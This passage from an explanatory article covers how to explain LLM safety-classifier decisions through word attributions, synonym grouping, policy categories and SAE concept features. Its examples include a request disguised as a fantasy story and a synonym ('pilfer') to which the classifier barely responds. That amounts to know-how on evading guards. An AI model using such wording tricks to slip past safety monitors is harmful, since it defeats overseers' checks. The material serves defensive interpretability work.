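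The word scores could still be useful to reviewers. In one example, a story about a magical realm disguised a request for a film script. "Script" and "movie" raised the detector's score in all three models tested, while phrases such as "magical realm" had weak or negative effects. An explanation based on a model's internals can therefore still score individual words, although the vector at each word also contains information about its neighbours, as with attention weights. Running the same calculation on the "steal" and "pilfer" prompts would show whether the substitute contributes to the score as the original word did.

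### Grouping synonyms and adding a category

A developer can get some of the benefits of explaining by concept without SAEs by treating related words as one unit. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes an attribution tool that can remove a group of words together and give it a single score. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that computing Shapley values for groups requires querying the model only with whole groups present or absent, which reduces the number of queries.

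Grouping helps with prompts like the earlier one that contains both "steal" and "rob". *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) points out that dividing importance among near-duplicates such as synonyms can obscure it. Suppose that prompt scores 0.90, but 0.85 with either word removed and 0.10 with both removed. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.05, but removing both together gives the group 0.80. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) distinguishes between scoring a group directly like this and adding up its members' scores, which would give only 0.10 here.

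Substitutes pose a different problem, because "steal" and "pilfer" usually occur in different prompts. A tool could report both under the heading "theft words", which would make the explanations easier to compare, but the classifier might still treat the two words differently. Suppose that 90 prompts contain "steal", with an attribution of 0.55 each, and ten contain "pilfer", with 0.05 each. The average for theft words is 0.50, which hides how little the classifier responds to "pilfer". Someone also has to decide which words belong in the group. A thesaurus would supply "pilfer" but not next year's slang, and "swipe" belongs only in prompts where it means "steal".

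Another option that takes little extra work is to show a policy category next to the highlighted words, for example "theft of personal data: 'pilfer', 'passwords'". Some guards already output a category, so they need no new model for this. However, the category and the words can come from separate calculations, as the prompt label and word labels do in Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail. A developer can check whether the highlighted words contributed to the category by deleting them and seeing whether the category's score falls.

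### Access to the model and to the words

Concept explanations require the classifier's internal activations, which a company that buys a guard as an online service usually can't see. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the closed one. But the smaller model's features would explain only its own decision, and the two models could flag the same prompt for different reasons. Concept explanations also require a suitable SAE. Fomin took features from layer 27 of Llama because that was the deepest layer with a ready-made SAE.

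A concept also leaves out wording that a reviewer needs. "How can I pilfer my flatmate's passwords?" and "How do I stop people pilfering my passwords?" are both about theft, so the same feature could fire on both. A reviewer who saw only "theft" would have to read the whole prompt to learn whether the user wanted to commit it or prevent it, which is slow when the prompt is a long document. Fomin's method can't point to the relevant passage because it reads the features at a single position, the marker that ends the user's message.

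Bricken and colleagues also tried taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. A tool that did this could record where the peak occurred and display "theft, strongest at 'pilfer'", so the reviewer would see the concept and the word. A developer could check the result by replacing "pilfer" with "remember" and seeing whether the feature switches off.
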